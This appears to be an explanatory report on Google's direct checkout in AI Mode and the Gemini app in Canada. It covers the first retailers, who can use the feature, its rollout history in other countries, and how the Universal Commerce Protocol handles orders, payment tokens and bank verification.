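# Google's direct checkout in AI Mode and the Gemini app in Canada

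## What did Google launch in Canada in November 2026?

Direct checkout lets people buy products from a retailer inside Google's AI services, without opening the retailer's website. Google began rolling it out in Canada on 4 November 2026. It works in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, and in the Gemini app, Google's general AI assistant for the web and phones. The first retailers were lululemon, which sells athletic clothing; Shoppers Drug Mart, a pharmacy chain; Simons, a department store chain from Quebec; and some of the shops that use software from Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company.

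*Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) reports on the blog post in which Sabrina Geremia, vice president and country managing director of Google Canada, announced the launch. Buyers pay with Google Pay, Google's payment service, using cards and delivery details saved in Google Wallet. The retailer remains the seller of record, the business that legally makes the sale and answers for the order, so someone who buys lululemon leggings this way buys them from lululemon, not Google. Google's and the retailer's systems communicate through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for exchanging carts, prices, orders and payment details between an AI service and a retailer.

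Google calls this "agentic commerce", meaning shopping in which an AI system carries out some of the steps for the buyer, with permission. Most of what the public knows about the launch comes from Google. CityNews' *Google AI lets Canadians buy from Lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart without leaving app* (2026), a Canadian Press story, attributes the news to the company, and Quintet worked from Geremia's post. Neither includes the number of products on sale or an account of a reporter's purchase.

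### From the question to the confirmation

Canadians could already use AI Mode and the Gemini app to look for products. *Shopping made easier with the Gemini app*, a post on Google's Canadian blog, gives the example of a user asking for gift ideas for a mother who likes baking and yoga, on a budget of $100. Gemini answers with a row of pictures of products for sale. For a user deciding between carry-on suitcases, it produces a table comparing their dimensions and weight. The products come from the Shopping Graph, Google's database of product listings, prices and stock, which Google says holds more than 50 billion listings. Direct checkout lets users pay at the end of such a conversation.

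The shopper starts by describing what they want, including any particular features, style or colour. Google's help page *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* lists the steps that follow. Gemini shows a set of products, and the shopper can open any of them to see a description, reviews and sellers. Listings eligible for direct checkout have a "Buy" button, which opens a checkout where Google Pay has already filled in the payment method and shipping address. The shopper reviews the order and presses "Pay with GPay". The instructions have no separate step for choosing a size, though someone buying clothes from lululemon or Simons would need to choose one.

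The retailer sends the confirmation email. Google lists the order's status, total and number under "My orders". Deleting an entry from that list does not cancel the order, and a buyer who wants to cancel or return an item has to contact the retailer. If the checkout ends in an error message and the order is missing from "My orders", Google advises the shopper to wait for the retailer's email, and if none comes, the order did not go through.

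Retailers supply their product listings to Google through an account called Merchant Center. Google explains in a help page for them that the "Buy" button appears only on listings to which the retailer has added a particular attribute. A jacket from a participating shop can therefore appear in an answer without the button, although CityNews reported that shoppers would be able to buy any option that Gemini or AI Mode presents from a partner retailer. Without the button, the shopper follows a link to the retailer's website and pays there, as before. Shoppers who see the button but would rather not use it can do the same, since Gemini can supply direct links to products.

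It is less clear how well the feature works on a phone. Google's numbered instructions for buying cover only the web version of Gemini, where Google says the button marks products eligible for purchase "within the Gemini web app". The same help page lists the mobile app and Gemini in Chrome, the assistant built into Google's browser, as places to get general shopping help. Quintet and CityNews just say "the Gemini app". For Canadians who want to follow Google's written steps, a computer is the better place to start.

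### Which retailers take part

*Google expands AI-powered shopping and direct checkout to Canadian consumers* (Toneguzzi, 2026), a report in the trade publication Retail Insider, also includes all four entries on the list of first sellers. The Shopify entry is the vaguest. Quintet and CityNews mention "select" or "some" Shopify merchants without naming any, so shoppers learn which ones take part when they come across a "Buy" button.

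French-speaking readers may have seen a shorter list of merchants. MinuteTech's *Google permet désormais d'acheter directement dans Gemini au Canada* (2026), which cites Google Canada's French announcement, lists Simons, lululemon and certain Shopify merchants. It does not mention Shoppers Drug Mart or Pharmaprix, the chain's name in Quebec.

The two lists do not strictly conflict, because MinuteTech describes the three it names as among the first participants. Shoppers Drug Mart probably belongs on the list. Three English-language reports name it, and its owner, the grocery and pharmacy group Loblaw, has its own agreement with Google. P2PI's *Loblaw, Google Partner to Offer Canadians Conversational AI Shopping* reports that Loblaw was the first large retailer in Canada to sign up for direct purchases through AI Mode and the Gemini app, with health, beauty and clothing products.

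The name may be missing in French because the Quebec stores were not part of the launch and Google Canada left them out of its French text. MinuteTech may equally have omitted it, since the site discloses that it used AI to condense official sources into the article, which an editor then checked. Shoppers Drug Mart is included in the launch, but it is unclear whether Pharmaprix is.

Google's first list of retailers, announced in November, is limited even with the Loblaw agreement. It omits two of Loblaw's other chains, Loblaws supermarkets and Real Canadian Superstore.

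### Who can use it, and for what

As of 25 November 2026, users of direct checkout in the Gemini app had to be 18 or over and signed in with a personal Google account. Work and school accounts did not qualify, nor did the supervised accounts that parents set up for children. Users also had to have the "History" setting switched on, which lets Google keep a record of past chats. To pay, they needed an address and a valid payment method saved in the account.

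Google excludes some goods from direct checkout. Its examples are products for which the seller has to check the buyer's identity, such as alcohol and tobacco, and digital goods that need customisation or special delivery. The full list may be longer. One of the first sellers is a pharmacy chain, but Google's help page does not mention medicines.

Google changed its separate help page for AI Mode some time between early October and 1 December. In *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India*, Schwartz (2026) compared the old wording with the new. Google previously limited checkout to signed-in adults using English in the United States. It now also allows checkout for "eligible merchants" in India, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, still in English. Read literally, the new wording applies the age and sign-in conditions only to users in the United States, and restricts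 only the merchants in the other countries. Google probably means both conditions to apply everywhere, as they do in the Gemini app.

Elsewhere on the same page, however, Google says readers can check out with eligible retailers from the US, Australia and India, but doesn't mention Canada. Schwartz took the headline from that sentence, and anyone who read only the headline would conclude that Canadians could not yet buy anything in AI Mode. Google has listed countries in several other places, including *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), a May post that promised the expansion to Canada.

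| Where Google lists the countries | Countries for checkout or shopping |
|---|---|
| Blog post of 20 May 2026 | Canada and Australia within months, the UK later |
| Merchant Center help page | US, Canada, Australia |
| AI Mode help page, description of the feature | US, Australia, India |
| AI Mode help page, conditions of use | US, and eligible merchants in India, Canada, Australia and the UK |
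| Gemini help page | 21 countries and regions, including Canada but not the UK |

Canada is missing from only one of the five. The Gemini list is weak evidence because it covers all shopping help, not only purchases. But the conditions of use, the part of the AI Mode page that governs who may buy, include Canada. Together with the 4 November announcement, that is enough to treat the omission as an incomplete edit. The sentence that omits Canada also omits the UK, which further suggests an incomplete edit.

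The language condition matters more for Canadians. Google Canada announced the feature in French as well as English, and one of the first sellers is a Quebec company with many French-speaking customers. If the help page is accurate, those customers can read about direct checkout in French but have to shop in English in AI Mode. The Gemini app may suit them better, because Google sets no language condition for shopping on its Gemini help page, though it does not state there that purchases work in French.

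MinuteTech describes the rollout as gradual, so even a person who meets every condition may not have had the feature on the first day. Neither Quintet nor MinuteTech reports a completion date from Google.

### What Google has promised for later

Google has announced two further steps. One, according to Quintet, is to work with retailers over the coming months on more checkout functions, such as applying loyalty rewards. Schwartz reports that account linking in AI Mode is available only in the US and India. The Gemini help page has instructions for linking a shop's membership programme to a Google account, but that page serves every country, so the instructions don't show that Canadians have the feature.

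The second step is to let more retailers join. Google currently chooses which ones can take part, and describes direct checkout as open to "selected merchants at this time". A retailer has to meet a set of requirements, fill in a form to express interest and then build the technical connection. In 2027, Google plans to offer a simplified UCP connection inside Merchant Center, so that more retailers can switch on direct checkout for their listings from their own accounts. Osmundson (2026) also reports this plan in *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*.

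The wider opening will come in 2027, after the 2026 holiday season, but Google has not said in which month or whether it will still vet the shops that apply. In a Google survey, 59 per cent of Canadian holiday shoppers said they planned to use an AI tool during the 2026 season. For them, direct checkout is limited to lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, Simons and whichever Shopify merchants Google has admitted so far.

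## How did Google move from listing products to taking orders?

Google previously took orders on its own pages through Buy on Google, which let shoppers in the United States order from listings in Google Search and Google Shopping while retailers delivered the goods and handled returns under their own policies. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Shutter Buy On Google Program In US* (2023) tentatively dates the programme to 2015 and mentions similar features from as early as 2011. Google closed it on Search and Shopping on 26 September 2023. Google's *Buy on Google ending in the US* (2023) gives 26 October as the end date on YouTube, where Search Engine Roundtable expected the programme to continue.

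A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that "a very limited number of merchants" used the feature. Google preferred a newer kind of link, which opened the retailer's own checkout page with the product already in the cart. According to Google's email to merchants, the value of sales rose by 1 to 10 per cent for retailers using the new link. That figure comes from Google's own data on retailers already in the pilot, so other retailers might not have gained as much.

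The spokesperson also said that Google's aim was "connecting shoppers directly with merchants". In May 2026, in a post promoting checkout on its own pages, Google wrote that its role "has always been to connect shoppers directly with businesses". Google has used the same principle to defend both designs, so that principle does not explain why the company changed course. The shortage of retailers is a more useful clue, because if Google was right about why Buy on Google failed, a second attempt would depend on getting more shops to join.

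### Buying when the price falls

In May 2025, Google previewed a version of AI Mode built for shopping at its I/O developer conference. Google's *Shop with AI Mode, use AI to buy and try clothes on* gives the example of someone looking for a travel bag. AI Mode first shows a panel of pictures. If the shopper adds that the bag is for a trip to Portland, Oregon, in May, AI Mode runs several searches at once to find out what makes a bag good for rain and long journeys, then suggests waterproof bags with easy-to-reach pockets.

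Google introduced agentic checkout in the same post. The shopper taps "track price" on a listing and enters a size, a colour and the amount they want to spend. If the price falls far enough, Google sends a notification. After the shopper confirms the details and taps "buy for me", Google adds the item to a cart on the retailer's website and pays there with Google Pay. Google planned to release both features in the United States in the following months.

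Canadians did not get AI Mode until 21 August 2025, when Google also extended it to more than 180 other countries and territories. iPhone in Canada's *Google Brings AI Mode to Search in Canada* (2025) reports that the site's attempt to use it that day returned a message that AI Mode was not available on the device or account.

Agentic checkout began rolling out in the United States on 13 November 2025, six months after the preview. The first sellers were Wayfair (furniture), Chewy (pet supplies), Quince (clothing and household goods) and some Shopify merchants, according to *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* by Srinivasan (2025), Google's vice president for ads and commerce. Google would buy only after the shopper had confirmed the purchase and the shipping details.

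On the same day, Google added product listings, comparison tables and prices to the Gemini app for users in the United States. Canadians got the same features on 13 March 2026, in English only. Google said then that it had also "recently" brought shopping features to AI Mode in Canada. By the spring of 2026, a Canadian could ask either service to compare suitcases, but still had to go to a shop's website to pay for one.

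### A shared standard for retailers

On 11 January 2026, Google announced UCP, a standard it had developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Google's *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* states that more than 20 other companies endorsed it, including the payment companies Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe and Adyen, and retailers such as Best Buy, The Home Depot, Zalando and Flipkart. UCP was meant to spare retailers from building a separate connection for every AI agent that might buy from them. That would make joining cheaper for a retailer that expects orders from several AI services, though it would still have to do the technical work once.

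Google first planned to use UCP for what it now calls direct checkout. Search Engine Journal's *Google Announces AI Mode Checkout Protocol, Business Agent* reported that the feature would start with retailers in the United States and expand to other countries later.

By then Google offered, or was about to offer, two easily confused ways to buy. With agentic checkout, a shopper who wants a particular pair of boots but thinks $180 is too much can set a limit of $140 and wait. If the price drops and the shopper approves the purchase, Google goes through the checkout on the retailer's website for them. With direct checkout, a shopper who accepts the current price presses "Buy", and Google's systems send the order straight to the retailer's systems through UCP, so neither a person nor an AI fills in the retailer's web pages. Google makes the same distinction in its help page for retailers, where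 agentic checkout buys "directly on a merchant's website", whereas UCP standardises an exchange of information with the merchant's own computers.

Both methods use Google Pay and require the shopper's approval, which may be why writers confuse them. The name adds to the confusion because "agentic" also describes UCP. The Keyword, a marketing news site, used "agentic checkout" for buying inside ChatGPT and for services from Microsoft and Perplexity. Google also used the phrase loosely in May 2026, when it wrote about payments infrastructure for "agentic checkout" in general. An article is about Google's agentic checkout feature if it describes Google completing an order on the shop's website after a price alert. Google announced that feature only for merchants in the United States, and it is not what Canadians received in November 2026.

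### The first purchases in the United States

Direct checkout began rolling out in the United States on 11 February 2026, a month after Google announced UCP. In her annual letter, *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026*, Srinivasan (2026) wrote that shoppers could buy from Etsy and Wayfair, with Shopify, Target and Walmart "coming soon". So only two of the five companies that had helped develop UCP were selling through it at the start. Endorsing UCP, as 20 or so other companies had, was even weaker evidence that a company would soon take orders this way.

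Some evidence of the American launch comes from outside Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026) reproduces screenshots from two people who follow Google Search closely. Glenn Gabe showed a "Buy" button followed by a checkout inside AI Mode, and Brodie Clark found the button on Wayfair listings. The article's writer could not see it yet. The Keyword reported that the button appeared only to people signed in to a Google account. That requirement and the gradual rollout may partly explain why some people saw the button and others did not. The screenshots show that the checkout existed, but not how many people used it.

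Google was already signing up Canadian sellers at this point. CCentral's *Loblaw partners with Google to allow customers to shop through AI Mode* (2026) appeared on 27 February, almost three months before Google announced that checkout would come to Canada and more than eight months before checkout launched there.

### The Universal Cart

At I/O in May 2026, Google announced the Universal Cart, a shopping cart that holds products from several retailers. According to Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026), shoppers would be able to add products while using Search or Gemini, and later YouTube or Gmail. Google's software then looks for price drops and tells the shopper when a product is back in stock. If someone building a computer adds incompatible parts from different shops, the cart flags the problem and suggests alternatives. It can also use information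 in Google Wallet to suggest which card would earn the best rewards.

Shoppers using the Universal Cart can pay on Google with Google Pay, or transfer their items to the retailer's website and pay there. In *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*, Southern (2026) describes the transfer as a one-way handoff. This transfer closely resembles the links with which Google replaced Buy on Google in 2023, so Google has kept that approach and now offers it alongside its own checkout.

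Google planned to release the Universal Cart in the United States in the summer but did not do so until mid-October. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US, with checkout built into Search* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair and Shopify sellers among the participants. Target and Walmart had still been "coming soon" in February.

Constantin also writes that Google's roadmap names Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom next. Google's May announcement promised those three countries UCP checkout but mentioned only the United States for the Universal Cart, so Canadian readers may be wrong to take the roadmap as a sign that the cart is coming to them. A Canadian who can buy one pair of leggings through Gemini may not be able to fill a cart from several shops.

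Google also began making it easier for American retailers to join. In October it started gradually opening a section of Merchant Center where retailers can choose to accept transferred carts, complete sales on Google, or let customers sign in with their store accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*, found that retailers still had to do the technical work first and wait for Google to select them. Google's pages did not give the number of retailers admitted. Canadian retailers are due to get this simplified connection in 2027, and the American version suggests that they may still need a developer and have to wait for access.

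### Which countries can buy now

Australia got direct checkout before Canada, although Google had promised it to both at the same time. *The Iconic, Kogan test Google's agentic AI checkout* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 19 June that Google had launched UCP in Australia for single-item purchases. The headline calls this "agentic AI checkout", but it was direct checkout. The first retailers included the general online store Kogan, the fashion retailer The Iconic, Adore Beauty, the hardware chain Bunnings and the pet shop chain Petbarn. They may not all have started on the same day, since iTnews' *Bunnings to sell through Google AI Mode* reported that Bunnings would start "within a fortnight". Canada followed on 4 November, about five and a half months after the promise.

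India's status is less clear. In late September, Google was testing a "Buy" button on products from Flipkart, a large Indian online retailer owned by Walmart. TechCrunch reported the test, and Сизов (2026) relays its report in Ukrainian in *Google тестує покупки на Flipkart через Gemini та AI Mode*. Only some users could see the button, on a small selection of smartphones, electronics and mobile accessories. One of TechCrunch's sources expected Google to expand the test in October, before India's festive shopping season. Google told TechCrunch only that it regularly tests new features.

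The Indian test may also have worked differently from the Canadian service. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Tests Flipkart 'Buy' Button Inside Gemini & AI Mode In India*, writes that the button took shoppers to Flipkart's checkout, and TechCrunch reports that they did not leave Google's AI interface. In Canada, the checkout is Google's own and uses Google Pay.

Reports from each country are better evidence of when checkout launched there than the AI Mode help page, which Google updates late. Schwartz reported a change to the page on 1 December 2026. The old wording, which covered only the United States, was still online on 6 October, more than three months after the Australian launch.

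| Country | What happened | Are purchases live? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rollout began in February 2026 with Etsy and Wayfair | Yes; users posted screenshots of the checkout |
| Australia | Google announced the launch in June 2026 | Yes, for single items at first |
| Canada | Rollout began on 4 November 2026 | Yes, according to Google |
| India | Google tested purchases from Flipkart in September 2026 | For some users at least; a full launch is unconfirmed |
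| United Kingdom | Google promised checkout for "later" in May 2026 | No reported launch |

Checkout in India has probably moved beyond the September test. Google planned to expand it in October and now mentions Indian retailers on its help page as places where people can check out. Neither the plan nor the help page shows how many Indian shoppers have the button or whether they pay through Google or Flipkart.

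The evidence for the United Kingdom is much weaker because it comes only from the help page's conditions of use. In mid-October Constantin still described the country as part of Google's future plans, so Google may have added it to the conditions before opening the service there.

No European Union country appears in the May plan or on the AI Mode help page. Constantin connects this with the €890 million fine that the European Commission imposed on Google in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. The Commission attributed €460 million of the fine to Google favouring its own services in search results, including shopping results. The fine cannot be the original reason for omitting EU countries, because Google had published its list of countries two months earlier. A connection is still plausible, because a checkout inside Search could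 raise the same objection.

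## What happens between tapping "buy" and receiving the order?

When a shopper taps "Buy" in AI Mode or the Gemini app, Google asks the shop's computers to start an order. The shop works out the cost, and Google shows it to the shopper. If the shopper approves, Google sends the shop a payment token, a coded stand-in for the card details, and the shop charges the card and ships the product. UCP defines the format of these messages. Its specification is public, but many of its functions are optional, so it describes only part of what Google and a particular shop do.

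Suppose a shopper in Ottawa buys a jacket for C$128.00 from a Canadian clothing shop that offers free shipping. The shop adds Ontario's 13 per cent harmonized sales tax (HST), which comes to C$16.64, so the buyer pays C$144.64. UCP messages give these amounts in cents, as 12800 for the jacket, 1664 for the tax and 14464 in total. This avoids the small rounding errors that computers can make with decimals.

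UCP's guide to its core concepts describes four parties to a purchase. The "platform" is the service the shopper uses, here Google, and the "business" is the shop. A "credential provider" manages the buyer's cards and addresses. A payment service provider, such as Stripe or Adyen, charges cards for the shop. The guide gives Google Wallet as an example of a credential provider, so Google fills two of the four roles in direct checkout.

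### What the standard covers and what Canadians can use

UCP has had four releases, each named by date. The newest is 2026-08-25, according to UCP's *Announcements* (2026). Some of its changes do not work with older software. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* reports that the developers restructured the data for delivery and buyer consent, so shops that use those parts must update their systems before adopting it.

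A newer version does not necessarily give buyers anything new. Shopify announced that its storefronts support the August release, but that the functions it supports had not changed. It is unclear which version Google uses with each of the other Canadian retailers.

The standard includes several functions that Google has not launched in Canada. *Universal Commerce Protocol* (Handa, 2026), a set of slides by a Google engineering director, shows what each release added.

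| Function | Release | Position in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout, payment and orders | January 2026 | Google offers these through direct checkout |
| Carts | April 2026 | Google has launched its Universal Cart only in the US |
| Loyalty benefits at checkout | August 2026 | Google has promised loyalty rewards for later |
| Grocery features | August 2026 | Google's first list of sellers omits Loblaw's supermarkets |

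The gap between what the technology supports and what shoppers can do is widest for groceries. The August release adds support for AI services to order food by weight and look up a shop's opening hours, but Search Engine Journal points out that this doesn't mean anyone can buy groceries through them yet.

### How Google and the shop agree on what to use

Before Google can order the jacket, its software has to find out what the shop's software can do. The shop publishes this information in a file called a profile at /.well-known/ucp on its website. Under the August UCP specification, the profile gives the shop's UCP version, the internet address for orders, the functions the shop supports and the ways it accepts payment. It can also contain the public keys that others use to check the shop's signatures.

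Google has a profile too, and must include the profile's address in every request. The shop fetches Google's profile, unless it has a recent copy, and compares it with its own. In principle, this lets a shopping service and a shop do business without a prior arrangement. Direct checkout is less open because Google selects the shops. Shops can also restrict which services they deal with.

The first thing to settle is the version of UCP. If the jacket shop supports the April and August releases and Google supports both, Google should choose August. The shop then goes through the functions in both profiles and keeps those they share. In this invented example, the shop has written its own loyalty extension, an add-on to the standard cart function:

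| Function | Shop's versions | Google's versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 2026-08-25 | 2026-08-25 | Stays |
| Delivery options, an extension of checkout | 2026-08-25 | 2026-08-25 | Stays |
| Cart | 2026-08-25 | None | Drops out |
| Loyalty points, an extension of cart | 2026-06-15 and 2026-10-01 | 2026-06-15 | Matches, then drops out |

The loyalty extension has its own version dates because outside developers can update their extensions whenever they like. The shop and Google both support the June version, so the extension passes the first test. If both had also supported the October version, the shop would have picked that one. The dates must match exactly, so a shop that supported only the October version would have had no match with Google.

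The shop then removes any extension that no longer has a function to extend. In this example, Google does not support the cart function, so the shop removes the loyalty extension. The shop would have kept it if it also extended checkout, because an extension needs only one remaining function to extend. The shop repeats this check until there is nothing left to remove, in case another extension depended on the loyalty one.

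The Ottawa buyer can still buy the jacket but won't earn points. If the two profiles had no usable functions in common, the shop would return an error. The error could include a link to the shop's website, where the buyer could order in the usual way.

### How the shop builds the order

Google starts a checkout session, the shop's record of this purchase, by sending the jacket's product number and a quantity of one. The shop replies with a session number, the jacket's name and price, and a link to its terms. In the sample messages that accompany UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the first reply also includes a notice that the buyer's email address is missing, so the session has the status "incomplete".

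Google then sends an update with the buyer's name, email and Ottawa address. Each update replaces the whole session, so Google has to resend the jacket's details and anything else it wants to keep. The shop uses the address to calculate the tax and decide which delivery options to offer. According to UCP's *Schema Reference*, the shop also chooses the currency, based on information such as the buyer's address and location.

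The shop offers free standard shipping, and Google sends back that choice. The totals in the shop's reply would look like this:

```
"totals": [
  {"type": "subtotal",    "amount": 12800},
  {"type": "fulfillment", "amount": 0},
  {"type": "tax",         "amount": 1664},
  {"type": "total",       "amount": 14464}
]
```

Google does not need to know the HST rate, because the shop does the calculation and Google displays the result. (UCP's own sample is a poor guide to the arithmetic. The buyer switches to express shipping for $10, but the total stays at $54, probably because whoever wrote the example forgot to change it.)

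The shop now has all it needs and changes the status to "ready_for_complete". The buyer checks the order and presses "Pay with GPay". Google sends the shop the payment token and a request to complete the session. Once the shop has taken the payment and created the order, it replies with the status "completed", an order number and a link to the order on its website.

Google may need fewer messages than this, since it already has the buyer's saved address when the checkout opens. Adyen's instructions for UCP describe a first request that contains the items, the shopper and the delivery details. The buyer would see the same checkout either way.

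A July 2026 draft of UCP's *Checkout Capability* defines six statuses. The shop always sets the status, and Google has to act on it.

| Status | Meaning | What Google does |
|---|---|---|
| incomplete | Something is missing or wrong | Corrects it or asks the buyer |
| requires_escalation | The shop needs the buyer to do something that Google cannot do through UCP | Sends the buyer to the shop's page |
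| ready_for_complete | The shop has all the information it needs | Can submit the order after the buyer approves |
| complete_in_progress | The shop has accepted the request and is processing it | Waits and checks for the result |
| completed | The shop has created the order | Shows the confirmation |
| canceled | The session has expired or is no longer valid | Starts a new session if the buyer still wants the jacket |

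The "complete_in_progress" status helps prevent duplicate orders. While the shop is processing the jacket order, Google must not change it or submit it again as a new purchase. Google can only check the order's status with the shop or, as a narrow exception, repeat a request if the shop's reply was lost. This also explains Google's advice to wait for the retailer's email after an error. The shop may have accepted the order even though its reply never reached Google.

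The shop also makes the final decision on whether an item is available. If a jacket shown in Gemini is sold out when Google tries to open a session, the shop returns an error and creates no session. The last jacket can also sell while the buyer is reading the order summary. An earlier reply from the shop does not guarantee that the jacket will still be available or that the payment will go through.

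### When the buyer has to finish on the shop's website

Google can fix some problems without sending the buyer elsewhere. If the shop rejects the format of a phone number, Google can reformat it and send another update. If the shop cannot deliver to the address, Google can ask the buyer for a different one.

Other problems require the shop's own page. In one of UCP's examples, a shop needs the buyer to choose a delivery time but cannot accept that choice through UCP. In such cases, the shop sets the status to "requires_escalation" and sends a link called "continue_url". Google should first fix any problem it can, such as the phone number, and then open the link so the buyer can finish the purchase with the shop. Shopify gives developers the same instruction for its storefronts.

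A shop can also use this status when the order is complete but the buyer has to review it. In another UCP example, a shop wants extra verification for orders over $500, though each shop would set its own rule. The C$144.64 jacket would go through under the example rule, but an order for four of them would need the extra verification.

Some information must appear before the buyer pays. If the jacket were a final-sale item, the shop could send a warning marked as a "disclosure". Google would have to show it next to the jacket and could not let the buyer close it. If Google's checkout could not display the warning properly, Google would have to send the buyer to the shop's website. The shop could instead choose a weaker kind of warning, which Google must still show but the buyer may be able to close.

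UCP also has rules for discounts that depend on who the buyer is. If Google passes on a claim that the buyer is a student, the shop can show a lower price while it checks the claim. It must not complete the sale until it has confirmed the claim or Google has withdrawn it. Under the standard, the shop and the platform decide how to verify the claim. Google has not announced student discounts for direct checkout in Canada.

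### How Google learns that the jacket has shipped

Once the session is complete, the shop packs and ships the jacket as it would any other order. It can send order updates to an address listed in Google's profile. UCP's guide shows an update with a tracking number and the note "Delivered to front door". Shops can report later changes, such as a refund, with the same kind of message.

It is unclear how much delivery information Canadian shops send or how much of it Google displays under "My orders", so buyers should keep the shop's emails. Buyers who change their mind at this stage can't use UCP's cancel function, which ends a checkout session before the purchase is complete.

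The shop must sign its updates with a private key, a secret number that only the shop should have, so that Google can tell they are genuine. Google checks the signature with the matching public key from the shop's profile. If someone intercepts an update and changes "shipped" to "delivered", the signature no longer matches and Google can reject the update.

Since the August release of UCP, shops publish these keys in a list called "keys" instead of the April version's "signing_keys". The new list uses a format that other systems can read too. If a thief steals a private key, the shop has to remove the matching public key from the list. Until it does, Google could accept the thief's messages as the shop's.

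### How the payment reaches the shop

UCP gives the shop and Google a way to agree on a payment method and pass along what the shop needs to charge the buyer, but it does not move the money. The instructions for each method are called a payment handler, and the payment company usually writes them. Google Pay has one, and so does Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service.

For the jacket, the shop's reply includes its Google Pay settings. In UCP's sample, these contain the shop's Google Pay merchant number, the card networks it accepts and the name of its payment gateway, the service that handles its card payments. Google passes the settings to Google Pay, which returns an encrypted payment token. Under UCP's guidance, payment companies should tie the token to one business, so that another shop cannot use it, and make it expire after a reasonable time, such as 15 minutes.

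Google sends the token to the shop when the buyer approves the order. The shop passes it to its payment processor, which decrypts it and charges C$144.64. In Adyen's version, the token works only once. The shop must never include the token in a reply to Google, so a thief has fewer messages to steal it from.

| Information | Google | Shop | Payment processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card details for the charge | Holds the card in Google Wallet | Receives only the encrypted token | Decrypts the token |
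| Card brand and last four digits | Sees them | Can receive them for display | Sees them when it charges the card |
| Jacket, delivery address and total | Sees them | Sees them | Needs the total; the rest depends on the shop |
| Result of the payment | Learns it from the shop | Learns it from the processor | Learns it from the bank |

The request can also contain the buyer's billing address, IP address and browser details, which help the shop look for fraud. UCP recommends but does not require that shops delete the fraud-related data once they no longer need it for the transaction.

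UCP is designed to keep card numbers away from both the platform and the shop. That separation is weaker in direct checkout, because Google is both the platform and the company that stores the card. The part of Google's system that communicates with the shop may handle only a token, but the buyer still has to trust Google with the card. The shop is better separated from the card number, so a thief who broke into its order records would not find the number from this purchase, provided the shop and its processor followed the rules.

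This arrangement should also make card security cheaper for shops. The July draft of the checkout rules says shops need not comply with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, to take payments this way, but the August overview says only that they can minimise the part of their business that the standard covers. The August wording is safer for a shop to rely on if it also takes cards on its own website.

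Under UCP, the jacket shop could accept Shop Pay and ask Google to show it first. Google can consider that preference or use its own ranking. In Canada, buyers pay for direct checkout with Google Pay, so a shop's preference for another wallet has no visible effect. The August release also adds an extension that lets a buyer split an order between two payment methods if both sides support it. Without the extension, the shop must reject an order with more than one payment method.

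### When the bank asks for verification

Banks sometimes ask online shoppers to prove they are the cardholder, for example by entering a code. The card industry's system for these checks is 3-D Secure (3DS). In UCP's simplest example, the bank declines the first attempt to charge the card and asks for verification. The shop sets the status to "requires_escalation" and sends a link. Google opens the link in a window, the buyer completes the bank's check, and Google tries again to complete the order.

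The August release added a more detailed method that runs the check during checkout. UCP's *Payment Authentication Extension* divides the check into two parts. Google may first have to load an invisible page that collects information about the buyer's device. According to UCP's *Payment Device Data Collection Action*, that page sends the information directly to the shop or its payment provider, outside UCP. If the bank wants more proof, Google then shows the buyer a page with the bank's question.

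UCP's *Payment 3DS Challenge Action* also keeps the contents of the bank's check out of UCP. Google learns that the buyer has finished with the page, but not whether the bank approved the payment. To find out, Google has to ask the shop for the latest status of the session, and it can keep asking for up to 30 seconds. The shop gets the result from its payment provider, then completes the order or reports a problem.

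If the buyer closes the window or the page fails to load, Google cannot reopen the same check. It first asks the shop whether the payment went through anyway. If it didn't, the shop can issue a new check, or Google can send the buyer to the shop's website. The jacket order may therefore show as "complete_in_progress" for a while even after the buyer has answered the bank.

This method works only if Google and the shop both support the new extension. Shopify adopted the August release without changing its functions, so that update alone did not add the extension to its shops. Canadian buyers may see the bank's question inside Google's checkout or on a separate page, depending on the shop.

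### Does direct checkout use AP2?

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a separate standard that Google started, records what a buyer has authorised an AI agent to pay for. It is most useful when the buyer is not there to tap "buy". Suppose the Ottawa shopper told an agent to buy the jacket if the price fell below C$130. The shop would receive the order from software and might want proof that a person had agreed to it.

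With AP2, the shop first signs the terms of the sale, including the jacket and the total of 14464. After the buyer consents, the platform creates two signed authorisations, called mandates:

- The checkout mandate covers the terms of the order. It contains a hash, a short code calculated from the order's details. If someone changes the total from 14464 to 15464, the same calculation gives a different code.
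- The payment mandate covers the payment itself, and ties it to this order so that nobody can use it for another one.

Google would send both mandates with the request to complete the order. The shop checks the first and the payment processor checks the second, and the payment goes ahead only if both are valid. In UCP's example of an autonomous purchase, the approval is signed with the buyer's private key on a screen that the AI agent does not control. Otherwise, an agent that made a mistake could also approve the mistaken purchase.

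Direct checkout does not need AP2, and it is unclear whether Google uses AP2 here. UCP's July draft requires the buyer to finish the purchase by hand in a trusted interface unless the AP2 extension is supported, and the "Pay with GPay" button appears to meet that requirement. A Canadian buying the jacket approves a specific order and price, so there is less need for a separate record of what the agent was allowed to do.

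Google's general statements about the two standards do not settle the question. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) describes UCP as compatible with AP2, but compatibility does not require Google or the shops to use it. UCP's website has a stronger claim, addressed to payment companies: "every authorization backed by cryptographic proof of user consent". That is too broad to describe every UCP purchase, because the specification makes AP2 optional and its ordinary Google Pay example has no mandates.

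A developer could get better evidence by checking whether a Canadian retailer's profile lists the AP2 extension. If it doesn't, Google and that retailer should not be using AP2 under that profile. If it does, the developer would still need to know whether Google supports the extension too.

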